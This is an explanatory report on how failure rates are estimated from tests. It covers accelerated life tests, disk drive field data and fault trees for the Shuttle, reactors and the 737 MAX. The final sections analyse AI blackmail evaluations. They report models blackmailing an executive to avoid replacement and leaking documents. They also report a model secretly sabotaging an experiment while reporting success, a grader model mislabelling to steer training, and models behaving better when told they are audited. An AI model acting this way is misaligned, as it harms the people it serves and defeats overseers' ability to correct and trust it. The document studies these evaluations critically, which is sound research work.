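Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint modelling accelerated life tests and field data for reliability prediction*, point out that the earlier method didn't account for conditions that change during use, and they add a model of random changes in the environment. They tried it on data from 78 pieces of resin-coated insulation that had been in ovens at 195°C, 220°C and 245°C, treating the coolest oven as the field. From the two hotter ovens alone, they estimated that 78% of the pieces would survive for 400 days at 195°C, with 95% confidence limits of 56% and 95%. Adding the data from the coolest oven raised the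 estimate to 96%. All 26 pieces in that oven lasted at least 470 days, but the joint estimate's accuracy isn't surprising because it used those results. The more useful finding is that the estimate from the hotter ovens was so imprecise, even though it extrapolated by only 25°C and the "field" was another laboratory oven at a constant temperature.

### Tests that only look for weaknesses

Engineers use highly accelerated life testing (HALT), the qualitative test for finding design flaws, mainly during product design. According to the National Research Council, the results can help them choose better components. They usually test with heat and vibration but not humidity, whose effects take too long to appear.

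Suppose a circuit board breaks after 20 minutes of HALT, when it has reached 110°C and is shaking hard. No acceleration factor can convert those 20 minutes into years of normal use, because the board went through several levels of stress, heat and vibration acted on it together, and nobody had a model of the failure in advance. The engineers will then redesign the board, so the result applies to a design that the company will never sell. Some engineers still try to predict life from a HALT, which Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list among the pitfalls of accelerated testing.

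Engineers also have to find the root cause of each failure and judge whether it could occur in normal use before deciding what to fix. Escobar and Meeker cite a case from the statistician Wayne Nelson, in which engineers made a costly effort to remove a type of failure that occurred only under high stress and would never have occurred in use. But engineers who dismiss a failure as unrealistic may leave a real flaw in the product. They can't tell from the test alone which mistake they are making, so they need to understand how the failure happened.

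### Disk drives in the laboratory and in use

Hard disks offer a way to check failure rates that come partly from accelerated tests. Manufacturers usually estimate a new disk's annual failure rate from accelerated life and stress tests or from field data on earlier products. They publish the result in the disk's datasheet, often as a mean time to failure of 1,000,000 to 1,500,000 hours. A figure of 1,000,000 hours means that about 0.88% of disks should fail in each year of continuous use, and 1,500,000 hours means about 0.58%. No manufacturer expects a disk to last 1,000,000 hours, which is 114 years.

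*Disk failures in the real world* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) compared these rates with supercomputing centres' and internet companies' replacement records for about 100,000 disks from at least four manufacturers. Among disks less than five years old, customers replaced between 0.5% and 13.5% a year, depending on the system and the type of disk. The average, weighted by the number of disks, was 3.01%, or 3.4 times the highest datasheet rate of 0.88%.

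Part of the gap arises because customers and manufacturers count failures differently. Customers replace a disk when it fails their own checks, which may be stricter than the manufacturer's. One manufacturer reported finding nothing wrong with 43% of the disks that customers returned. If 43% of all the replaced disks were healthy, the average falls to about 1.7% a year, which is still about twice the highest datasheet rate. Some real failures are also missing from the records. One supercomputing centre replaced 11,000 disks after a lubricant broke down and caused frequent errors, but these replacements aren't recorded as failures.

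Conditions of use probably explain some of the remaining gap. Manufacturers' tests assume, for example, that the temperature stays below a certain limit and that staff handle the disks in certain ways, and these assumptions may not hold in real data centres. Schroeder and Gibson found little difference between expensive types of disk with a reputation for reliability and cheaper ones, and they suggest that heat, workload and other conditions may matter more than the type of disk. If so, a buyer could learn more from the replacement records of a similar data centre than from comparing datasheets.

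The disks also wore out earlier than the usual models predict. Engineers commonly assume that disks fail often in their first months, then at a low, steady rate until they are at least five years old. In the system with the longest records, the replacement rate nearly doubled from one year to the next early on and kept rising. By the fourth and fifth years, it was 7 to 10 times the rate implied by the datasheet. A single mean time to failure can't describe this pattern. The bound in the chip example has the same weakness, because its formula treats 1,000 chips running for nine years as equivalent to 78 million chips running for one hour, which is true only if chips don't become more likely to fail as they age.

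## How do fault trees estimate events too rare to count, and how have the estimates fared?

Schroeder and Gibson could check datasheets against about 100,000 disks, but engineers estimating how often a reactor will melt down or a spacecraft will be lost have far fewer failures to count. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, the NASA safety analyst Boyer (2017) uses space stations as an example. If a thousand of them had operated for 50 years and 60 had been lost, engineers could calculate the failure rate by division. But there was only one, and it had operated for about ten years without being lost.

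Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to break a rare event down into more common ones, such as a pump failing to start, whose probabilities they can estimate from data. Boeing and Bell Labs developed the method around 1960 to study launch systems for nuclear weapons, and the nuclear power industry adopted it in the 1970s.

### From the unwanted event down

The analyst starts with the unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, advise taking small steps, because an analyst who jumps ahead may miss a cause. For example, if no signal comes out of a device, either no signal went in or the device failed.

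Symbols called gates connect each event to its causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough to produce the event, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen. The analyst stops tracing causes at basic events, for which failure data exist. A valve may have more than a hundred parts, but listing them is of little use if nobody knows how often each one breaks.

Suppose a plant has two backup pumps in case its main cooling system fails. Either pump can cool the plant alone, but both run on the same power supply. (This example and its numbers are invented.) The top event is "no backup cooling", and the tree has two levels:

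- No backup cooling: the power supply fails OR both pumps fail.
- Both pumps fail: pump A fails AND pump B fails.

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. This tree has two: failure of the power supply, and failure of both pump A and pump B. A cut set with only one event deserves particular attention because that event can cause the top event by itself.

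To find the probability of a cut set, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of its events, provided that they are independent. The probability of the top event is then roughly the sum over the cut sets. (The exact formula for two causes is A + B − AB, but the last term is tiny when both probabilities are small.) If each pump fails to start 1 time in 100, and the power supply fails 1 time in 100,000, then

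P(no backup cooling) = 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.00001 = 0.00011

This is a conditional failure rate, since the plant needs the pumps only when the main cooling has failed. The failure of the main cooling is the initiating event, and its frequency is the exposure. If it happens once in ten years, the plant will lose all cooling 0.1 × 0.00011 = 0.000011 times a year, or once in about 91,000 years. A full analysis adds up such products for every initiating event the analysts can think of, including fires and floods, as in the exposure identity. (One could draw a similar tree for blackmail by an AI agent.)

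Analysts must find the cut sets before multiplying probabilities, because one basic event may appear in several places in the tree. Boyer describes a spacecraft that can survive a leak of hydrazine, a rocket propellant, if its equipment detects the leak and closes the right valves. A failed controller appears under both "leak not detected" and "leak not isolated". An analyst who treated these as independent events would count the controller's failure twice, turning a 1 in 1,000 chance into 1 in 1,000,000.

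### When both pumps fail for the same reason

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if the two pumps fail independently. Real pumps often come from the same factory, and the same people maintain them. In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of check valves that a crew installed backwards, which nobody noticed because nobody tested the valves afterwards. Analysts use the term "common-cause failure" only for shared causes that the tree doesn't show separately, so it doesn't cover a shared power supply, which they draw as its own event.

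The simplest way to allow for such causes is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause and therefore disable its twin as well. If each pump fails with probability q, then

P(both fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

Here is the effect of a β of 5% on the plant:

| Cause | Per million failures of main cooling, pumps independent | Per million failures of main cooling, β = 5% |
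|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail separately | 100 | 90 |
| Both pumps fail from a common cause | 0 | 500 |
| Power supply fails | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 110 | 600 |

The plant now loses all cooling about once in 17,000 years rather than once in 91,000, although each pump is as reliable as before. A third pump of the same type would hardly help. If the pumps failed independently, it would cut their contribution from 100 per million to 1, but with a β of 5% the contribution stays above 500 per million.

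The assumption of independence matters more when the components are more reliable. If two pumps each fail 1 time in 1,000, a β of 5% makes a double failure 51 times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. Boyer gets a similar factor, 48, for a pair of valves with a β of 4.7%.

That 4.7% came from generic data published by the US nuclear regulator. NASA used such data for most of the Space Shuttle because it had too few failures of its own. Boyer puts typical values of β between 0.1% and 10%. For the plant above, those two values give totals of about 120 and 1,090 per million, so the estimate can change ninefold depending on a β that the analyst may have had to take from generic data. Engineers can reduce their dependence on β by using two different kinds of pump, which are less likely to share a weakness.

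### The Space Shuttle

According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a calculation during the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. The result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA lost two in 135 flights, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million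 at the managers' figure and 39% at the engineers' figure.

The managers didn't get their number from a fault tree. Feynman quotes a document in which NASA contrasted "numerical probability usage" with "engineering judgment" and preferred judgment for crewed flights. Counting past failures would have given NASA a better estimate. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that great care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

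NASA later produced proper estimates, some of them for flights that had already taken place:

| Source of estimate | Risk of losing the Shuttle, per flight |
|---|---|
| Managers, as reported by Feynman | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, as reported by Feynman | about 1 in 100 |
| Limited risk assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full risk assessment, 2009 | 1 in 85 |
| Retrospective estimate for the first flight, in 1981 | 1 in 12 |
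| Actual losses, 1981–2011 | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |

The retrospective figure comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which used NASA's latest risk model to recalculate the risk at earlier milestones, given the design at the time. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and was still about 1 in 10 when Challenger launched. It then fell in steps, mostly after accidents exposed problems. At a risk of 1 in 12 to 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss was only about 8–12%, so either NASA was lucky or the retrospective figures are somewhat too high.

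*2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues) argues that its estimated risk of 1 in 85 per flight agrees closely with the two losses in 129 flights up to then. The agreement is weak evidence that the method can predict accidents, because the analysts already knew about both losses and had built them into the model. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the estimate applies to the Shuttle after the repairs that followed Columbia, whereas the flight record averages over almost three decades of changing designs.

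It is fairer to compare the true risk with what a careful analysis would have predicted without this knowledge. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents from the retrospective estimates. They estimated that the true risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed analysis would have given. If the true risk was 1 in 10, NASA's analysts would have estimated about 1 in 50. This would have been too low, but it would have been about 2,000 times the managers' figure and alarming enough to be useful.

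### Branches nobody drew

Most of that fivefold error came from accident sequences that analysts had missed or whose probability they had greatly underestimated. Hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in one of Challenger's boosters and struck the external fuel tank. A piece of foam from Columbia's tank knocked a hole in the wing, which let in hot plasma during reentry. In both cases, a failure in one part of the vehicle damaged another part that it was not supposed to affect. Tests of separate subsystems tend to miss such interactions, and a fault tree that follows only the designed connections between parts omits them too.

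Redundancy also failed in the seals. Each booster joint had a second rubber ring in case the first one leaked, but the cold on the morning of the launch stiffened both.

Nuclear reactors have a similar record. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first modern analysis of this kind, estimated that the core of a US reactor would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with core melting worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the forecast rate. With so few accidents, the difference could be bad luck, though at the forecast rate the chance of three or more was only about 4%. The forecast was also for US reactors, while two of the three accidents happened elsewhere, and Chernobyl had a very different design.

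The rate also depends on whether we count accidents or reactors. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima after one tsunami knocked out their power. Counting each reactor gives a total of five meltdowns, or one in 3,000 reactor-years. An analysis that treats each reactor separately will miss the chance of several melting down at once.

Human behaviour was also missing from the trees. The accident at Three Mile Island became a partial meltdown mainly because the control room lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem. The *Reactor Safety Study* had left this out when it estimated how likely the reactor was to go without emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions that were beyond the scope of the risk analyses of the time. The probability of an action nobody has imagined is harder to estimate than the probability that someone forgets a step in a procedure.

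Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin for such unknown risks. It would be zero for a well-tested system, but could be as much as nine times the calculated risk for a new one built under extreme time pressure, with safety a low priority. These margins are rough because they come mainly from a few rocket programmes. Still, new designs need some allowance. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, observe that new rockets have failed much more often in their early flights than risk assessments predicted. The assessments typically describe a mature rocket, after testing and early failures have exposed many of its faults.

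### Pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. A control function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor was faulty, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

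Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and counter it within about four seconds. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had considered the outcome catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor fault behind it. In the real flights, that fault also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so Boeing had in effect measured a conditional failure rate under conditions that didn't match those flights.

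This assumption about pilots also determined how closely Boeing had to examine the machinery. Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Indonesia's accident investigators pointed out that this classification didn't require a fault-tree analysis. The US nuclear regulator's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) calls the choice of external boundary perhaps the most vital decision in defining a system. If analysts place the pilots outside the boundary and assume that they will cope, they can underestimate how dangerous a fault is.

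After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, estimated how many more there would be if Boeing didn't correct MCAS. The answer was about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said in December 2019 that the estimate assumed 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds. In simplified form, the calculation is

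fatal accidents = activations caused by faulty sensors × share of crews who fail to recover

If 1 crew in 100 failed to recover, 15 accidents would correspond to about 1,500 such activations over the fleet's lifetime. This figure is rough because the FAA's full calculation had more factors. If 1 crew in 10 failed to recover, the same number of activations would lead to 150 accidents.

The few real cases suggest that 1 in 100 was much too optimistic. A faulty sensor is known to have triggered MCAS on three airline flights before regulators grounded the aircraft, and two of them crashed. The other flight was in the same aircraft as the Indonesian crash, a day earlier, and the crew recovered with the help of an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, and crews may have recovered on other flights without anyone recognising the cause. But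 if the true crash rate on such flights had been 1 in 100, the chance of at least two crashes in three flights would have been about 1 in 3,400.

After making its estimate, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, relying on a notice that reminded pilots what to do. The second crash came about three months later, when only a few hundred of the aircraft were in service. If the estimate of 15 accidents over the lifetime of a fleet of thousands had been right, another crash so soon would have been very unlikely.

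### Ranking the causes

Defenders of fault trees argue that the trees are mainly useful for showing engineers which causes contribute most to the risk, and so what to fix. Boyer cites the common advice to ignore the absolute estimate and trust the ranking. One exercise in Boyer's slides has a room with two lights, which goes dark if the power fails, the fuse blows or both bulbs burn out. Power failures account for 82% of the times the room goes dark, the fuse for 16% and the bulbs for less than 2%. Better bulbs would make almost no difference, and that would hold even if every probability were too low by a factor of three.

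Analysts can rank a cause by how much the risk would fall if it never happened, or by how much the risk would rise if it were certain to happen. In the cooling example, eliminating common causes would reduce the risk by about 83%, and eliminating power failures by less than 2%. But if the power supply were certain to fail, the risk would rise about 1,700-fold. Engineers should therefore spend money on making the pumps less alike, but they should not neglect the power supply just because it currently contributes little to the risk.

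Hamlin and colleagues ranked the Shuttle's risks in this way. In 2009 the largest was a strike by a micrometeoroid or orbital debris, at 31% of the total risk, and the second was a catastrophic main-engine failure, at 13%. The top ten scenarios accounted for about 74%. Such a ranking can save money. Boyer, for example, describes a proposed spacecraft modification that addressed scenarios ranked as low as 54th and 234th. It would not have made the crew any safer, and accidental operation of the new equipment would have made losing the mission more likely.

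The *Reactor Safety Study* also proved useful despite its low estimate. According to Boyer, the study went unused until the accident at Three Mile Island, and then gave insights into the accident that would have been hard to get any other way.

A ranking still depends on the probabilities behind it. Boyer warns that when analysts estimate different events by different methods, the order may be as doubtful as the total. A crack in a turbine wheel entered NASA's top ten in 2009, in ninth place, because analysts had found that its old failure probabilities were unsubstantiated. A ranking also leaves out causes that nobody has thought of, and places a cause too low if everyone underestimates it. Debris striking the Shuttle during launch topped NASA's 2006 list, three years after a piece of foam destroyed Columbia.

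## What kind of test is an AI blackmail evaluation?

Engineers use crash tests, accelerated life tests and fault trees in different ways to estimate field failure rates from test results, and each method works only if the test is suitably designed. Researchers instead developed blackmail evaluations by searching for situations in which AI models misbehave. The best-known example is the 2025 study in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs.

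### The 2025 study

In the study's opening demonstration, Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, operate a desktop computer as "Alex", an agent that oversaw a fictional company's email. Its instructions were to promote American industrial competitiveness. Alex handled routine messages normally until it read that the new technology chief, Kyle Johnson, would shut it down at 5 p.m. and replace it with a system that had a more global focus. Other emails revealed that Johnson, who was married, was having an affair. With seven minutes left, Alex listed five options, including doing nothing and telling all the employees about the affair. It then sent Johnson a message that hinted at the affair and urged him to talk privately before anyone made an irreversible decision.

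Operating a desktop was too slow for hundreds of experiments, so the researchers rewrote the scenario as text. The model reads the company's emails, some irrelevant, and can send its own without human approval. The prompt asks it to think about its next steps before acting. The researchers ran 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers through the scenario 100 times each. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then classified the transcripts, with some help from automatic text matching.

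The researchers varied two pressures on the model. To create a goal conflict, they told it that its primary goal was to serve American interests, while the emails showed the company turning towards a global outlook. To create a threat, they had the emails announce that the company would replace the model later that day. In the version with only a threat, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails said that its replacement had exactly the same priorities. These are the blackmail rates for eight of the 16 models:

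| Model | Goal conflict and replacement threat | Replacement threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

In a control version with neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone. This is good evidence that the two pressures caused the blackmail. It is much weaker evidence of how rare unprovoked blackmail is, because 100 runs without a failure only put the upper limit on the rate at about 3% for each model.

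Chance adds little error to the high rates. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate of 96%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 98%. The choice of scenario matters far more. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta had the same rate when both pressures were applied together, but with the threat alone, one stopped blackmailing and the other still did so in half its runs. Llama 4 Maverick looked safe until a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

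Llama also did worse in a second scenario, in which someone claiming to represent a rival company asks the agent for secret defence blueprints. When the agent had a goal conflict but faced no threat, Llama leaked the documents in 44% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 57% and GPT-4.1 in 99%. In a third scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the agent could cancel the emergency alert. Seven of the ten models tested cancelled it in more than half their runs.

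The researchers also tried forbidding the behaviour by adding three rules to the system prompt, one of which told the model not to use personal affairs as leverage. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its rate of leaking blueprints fell from 96% to 75%. The leak rate also varied with the model's assigned goal, from 2% to 84% across eight goals. It was lowest when the goal told the model to put ethical principles first.

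An agent could also use the affair to do harm without blackmailing anyone. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Johnson's wife, pretending to be an automated security system. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told every employee about it. Anthropic describes both as harmful behaviour other than the kind under study, so a low blackmail rate doesn't mean that the model behaved well in the remaining runs.

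### How the scenario pushes models towards blackmail

Anthropic refined its prompts on two models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* reproduces comments by Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, who said the team had gone through hundreds of prompts and that getting the models to blackmail anyone "wasn't trivial".

Much of this work was closing off alternatives. The emails imply that other employees have already tried to change Johnson's mind, so an honest appeal looks hopeless. The chief executive and the board are out of reach, so nobody can overrule him in time. Getting him fired wouldn't help either, because his likely successors agree with him. Anthropic left the model a single way to resist replacement so that researchers could compare models by one number. If there were ten ways, the misbehaviour would be scattered over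 ten categories and hard to count.

The drawback is that the measured rate comes from a choice between failure and harm, which Anthropic acknowledged is much starker than most real work. An agent in a real office could usually ask somebody or wait. Anthropic also warned of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage should eventually go off. The prompt puts the shutdown and the affair close together, and a model may use the affair because it seems to be there for a purpose. The test might also understate how often models would blackmail, since Claude Opus 4 did so more often in runs where it stated that the situation was real.

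Anthropic tuned the scenario only on its own models, but it also elicited blackmail from other companies' models without any changes. Mowshowitz gives this result a lot of weight because it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one company's training. It doesn't establish what the models share, which may be a weakness in their safety training or exposure to the same stories about threatened machines.

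### Later runs of the same scenarios

Anthropic published its code, so other researchers could repeat the tests. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* applied the blackmail scenario to small models, as measured by their number of parameters, or adjustable values. Ministral 8B blackmailed in 18% of runs. When the researchers added three lines to the system prompt, including a statement that all strategies were acceptable, the rate rose to 68%. Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from 28% to 61%, while three other small models stayed at 0% or 1%. The added lines were more explicit than a typical business's instructions, but developers do tell agents to take whatever actions a task needs.

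In May 2026 the same project expanded to 22 models from nine developers, with up to five versions of the system prompt. One version added safety rules, two told the model that a compliance team would or would not review its actions, and one was permissive. The safety rules had very different effects on different models:

| Model | Blackmail rate, original prompt | Blackmail rate, with safety rules |
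|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash would therefore behave very differently for a business that ran it with the safety rules than for one that ran it without them. GPT-4.1's rate was also 24 percentage points lower when the prompt said that a compliance team would review its actions than when it said that nobody would. In a related experiment, *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026) told three leading models how likely an audit was, from 0% to 95%. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose.

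Five then-recent models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7) had blackmail rates of 0% or 1% under every version of the prompt. Developers had trained some newer models against such behaviour, but a model may also recognise such a famous scenario. Anthropic had already stopped reporting full results from its blackmail suite for one model in October 2025, as the programmer Simon Willison noted, partly because the model's responses often included statements that it was being tested.

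Newer models were not always safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% of runs, and each new DeepSeek model had a higher rate under the original prompt than the one before. A low rate of harmful behavior in one scenario did not reliably predict a low rate in another. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed, apparently because it couldn't carry out the plan coherently, but it leaked secrets in 49% of runs. Kimi K2.6 blackmailed in 71% of runs but let the executive die in only 4%.

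A scenario that no model fails can't measure an improvement. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used the blackmail and espionage scenarios to test a prompting method meant to improve ethical reasoning. In the espionage scenario, every model clearly refused to leak the files, with or without the method. In the blackmail scenario, the method made some responses so long that the length limit cut them off mid-refusal, and they no longer counted as clear refusals. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test will need harder, less widely known scenarios. IIHS introduced its small-overlap test for a similar reason.

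### New scenarios in 2026

Lynch and colleagues wrote new scenarios for their summer 2026 study, which covered 14 models from six developers. They used Petri, a tool in which an AI model, called the auditor, plays the people in the scenario and supplies the results of the tested model's actions. A third model, GPT-5.5, classified most of the transcripts.

The study describes four types of failure, none of which is blackmail by the model for its own purposes. In the first scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on its own inner states. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of those it did so secretly, for example by replacing the approved data with zeros and then reporting a successful run. Most of the other 11 models also interfered at times, but they told the team, with one exception in 220 runs.

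In the second scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to help close it down, and the files show a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder. DeepSeek V4 altered potential evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In those runs the models complied with a harmful request, whereas the models in the 2025 study acted against the people they worked for. Blackmail can also be a form of compliance. In a related scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member.

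The third failure concerns models that grade other models. The researchers told the grader that if it truthfully labelled a refusal as disobedience, the label would help train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of 90 attempts. When the researchers kept the same transcripts but reversed the consequence, the figure fell to 17%.

The fourth scenario comes closest to pressure on a person. An agent at an AI company believes its employer has published a misleading safety result. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 could not contact outsiders itself, so it turned to a frightened junior employee. It gave her documents, reminded her what was at stake and drafted the message she eventually posted, while assuring her that it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower. The researchers had no reliable automatic way to count this kind of coaching, and counted only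 cases where the model itself sent confidential information outside the company. That happened in at most 3 of 20 runs for any model.

With 20 runs, chance is a serious problem. Lynch and colleagues gave Wilson 95% confidence intervals for these counts. A Wilson interval contains every true rate r that is reasonably compatible with the observed rate over n runs, meaning that

|observed rate − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

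The more familiar method puts the observed rate on the right-hand side instead of r. After 0 failures in 20 runs, that would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if 20 runs had proved the behaviour impossible. The Wilson interval is more sensible:

| Failures in 20 runs | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 16% |
| 1 | 1% to 24% |
| 3 | 5% to 36% |
| 11 | 34% to 74% |
| 19 | 76% to 99% |

A model with no failures could therefore have a higher true failure rate than a model with three. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but not to rank models. More runs would narrow the intervals, but a ranking would still be unfair because the researchers developed each scenario mainly on a few models. The intervals also don't account for mistakes by the model that classifies the transcripts.

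### Comparison with a crash test

The 2025 study, like a crash test, put every model through the same set-up and measured a conditional failure rate, which is how often models failed in that set-up. It also varied the goal conflict and the threat separately, much as a crash laboratory might vary speed and overlap.

IIHS studied fatal crashes and built a barrier to reproduce one common type. Anthropic had no real blackmail cases to copy, and chose its scenario because certain models failed in it. The equivalent in crash testing would be to move the barrier around until two particular cars collapsed, and then crash everyone else's cars in the same way. Such a test could show that other cars can collapse too, but it would be a poor basis for ranking them.

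A crash laboratory also has fixed tolerances for speed and overlap. Nobody has worked out similar tolerances for prompts, and changes that look minor can greatly affect the results. In the grading experiment, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate rose from 50% to 74% when Lynch and colleagues allowed it longer answers, because the original limit had cut some answers off before the label. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80% of runs in the 2025 study and in 91% of runs in the 22-model replication. With 100 runs each, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 40 times. The replication used different software and a different model to judge the transcripts, which may explain the part of the gap not due to chance.

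Given this kind of variation, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* tying a reported incident rate to a specific version of the measurement procedure instead of treating it as a property of the model alone. For a blackmail rate, that would mean reporting at least the scenario, system prompt, length limit and judge.

The designers of the small-overlap test had some evidence that good performance carried over to other set-ups. But the ranking of AI models changes from one scenario to the next, as it did for Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 2.5 7B. Lynch and colleagues want researchers to create fixed, shared scenarios that favour no developer, which would bring these evaluations closer to crash tests. Researchers would still need to check the results against field data, as Kahane and Farmer did for cars.

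### Comparison with accelerated life tests and fault trees

A quantitative accelerated test needs a scale of stress, such as temperature, on which engineers can place both the test and normal use. The blackmail scenario has no such scale. A model either faces replacement or doesn't, and researchers have no unit for measuring how hard the chief executive is to reach. Without a scale, they can't calculate an acceleration factor.

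They also can't spot a misleading result by comparing several levels of stress, as engineers did with electromagnet insulation. The blackmail study switches each pressure on or off. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate went from 0% in the control to 86% with a threat, and without measurements in between, we can't tell whether the rate climbs gradually or jumps once the story becomes dramatic enough.

The stated audit probability in *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* is closer to a proper scale, because researchers can raise and lower it. But ordinary system prompts probably don't mention an audit probability, so it is unclear which point on the scale represents normal use.

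Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses sampling temperature as the stress. This setting makes a model's choice of words more or less random. Broadwater gave each model the same safety-related prompts many times and estimated the chance of an unsafe or incoherent response. Models with similar scores on a conventional test, which tries each prompt only a few times, had quite different failure rates. The method gives more trustworthy conditional failure rates, and its main temperatures are ones businesses might use, but its prompts come from a benchmark rather than from a sample of what users ask. Broadwater thinks a few hand-picked adversarial prompts, such as the one in a blackmail scenario, are good for finding vulnerabilities but can't give a meaningful estimate of how often a system fails.

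Pan and colleagues apply the term "accelerated testing" to AI agents. Following earlier work by Hong and others, they describe three ways to accelerate a test: running more tasks, making the inputs harder, and making the environment harsher, for instance by causing tools to fail. Running more tasks is like running a washing machine more often, and it is the only one of the three with an obvious acceleration factor. A blackmail evaluation relies on harder inputs. For such tests, Pan and colleagues aim to learn how an agent's performance deteriorates and whether its operators can detect and contain the failure, which is a more modest goal than predicting a failure rate.

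Like a fault tree, the 2025 study shows which combinations of conditions are enough to cause blackmail. A replacement threat was usually enough by itself for Claude Opus 4 but not for GPT-4.1, so an analyst would have to draw a different tree for each model. The details that close off alternatives to blackmail would go under an AND gate, since the scenario requires all of them at once. The study does not give the probability of each condition, which is the other half of a fault-tree analysis.

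### A search for weaknesses

A blackmail evaluation most resembles a qualitative accelerated test such as HALT. Both are designed to find failures, and both combine several stresses without a model of how they interact. Escobar and Meeker call it "very risky" to predict normal use from such tests, because engineers change the design in response. Blackmail rates go out of date in the same way. Claude Opus 4 had a rate of 96%, but Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 0% in the 2026 replication.

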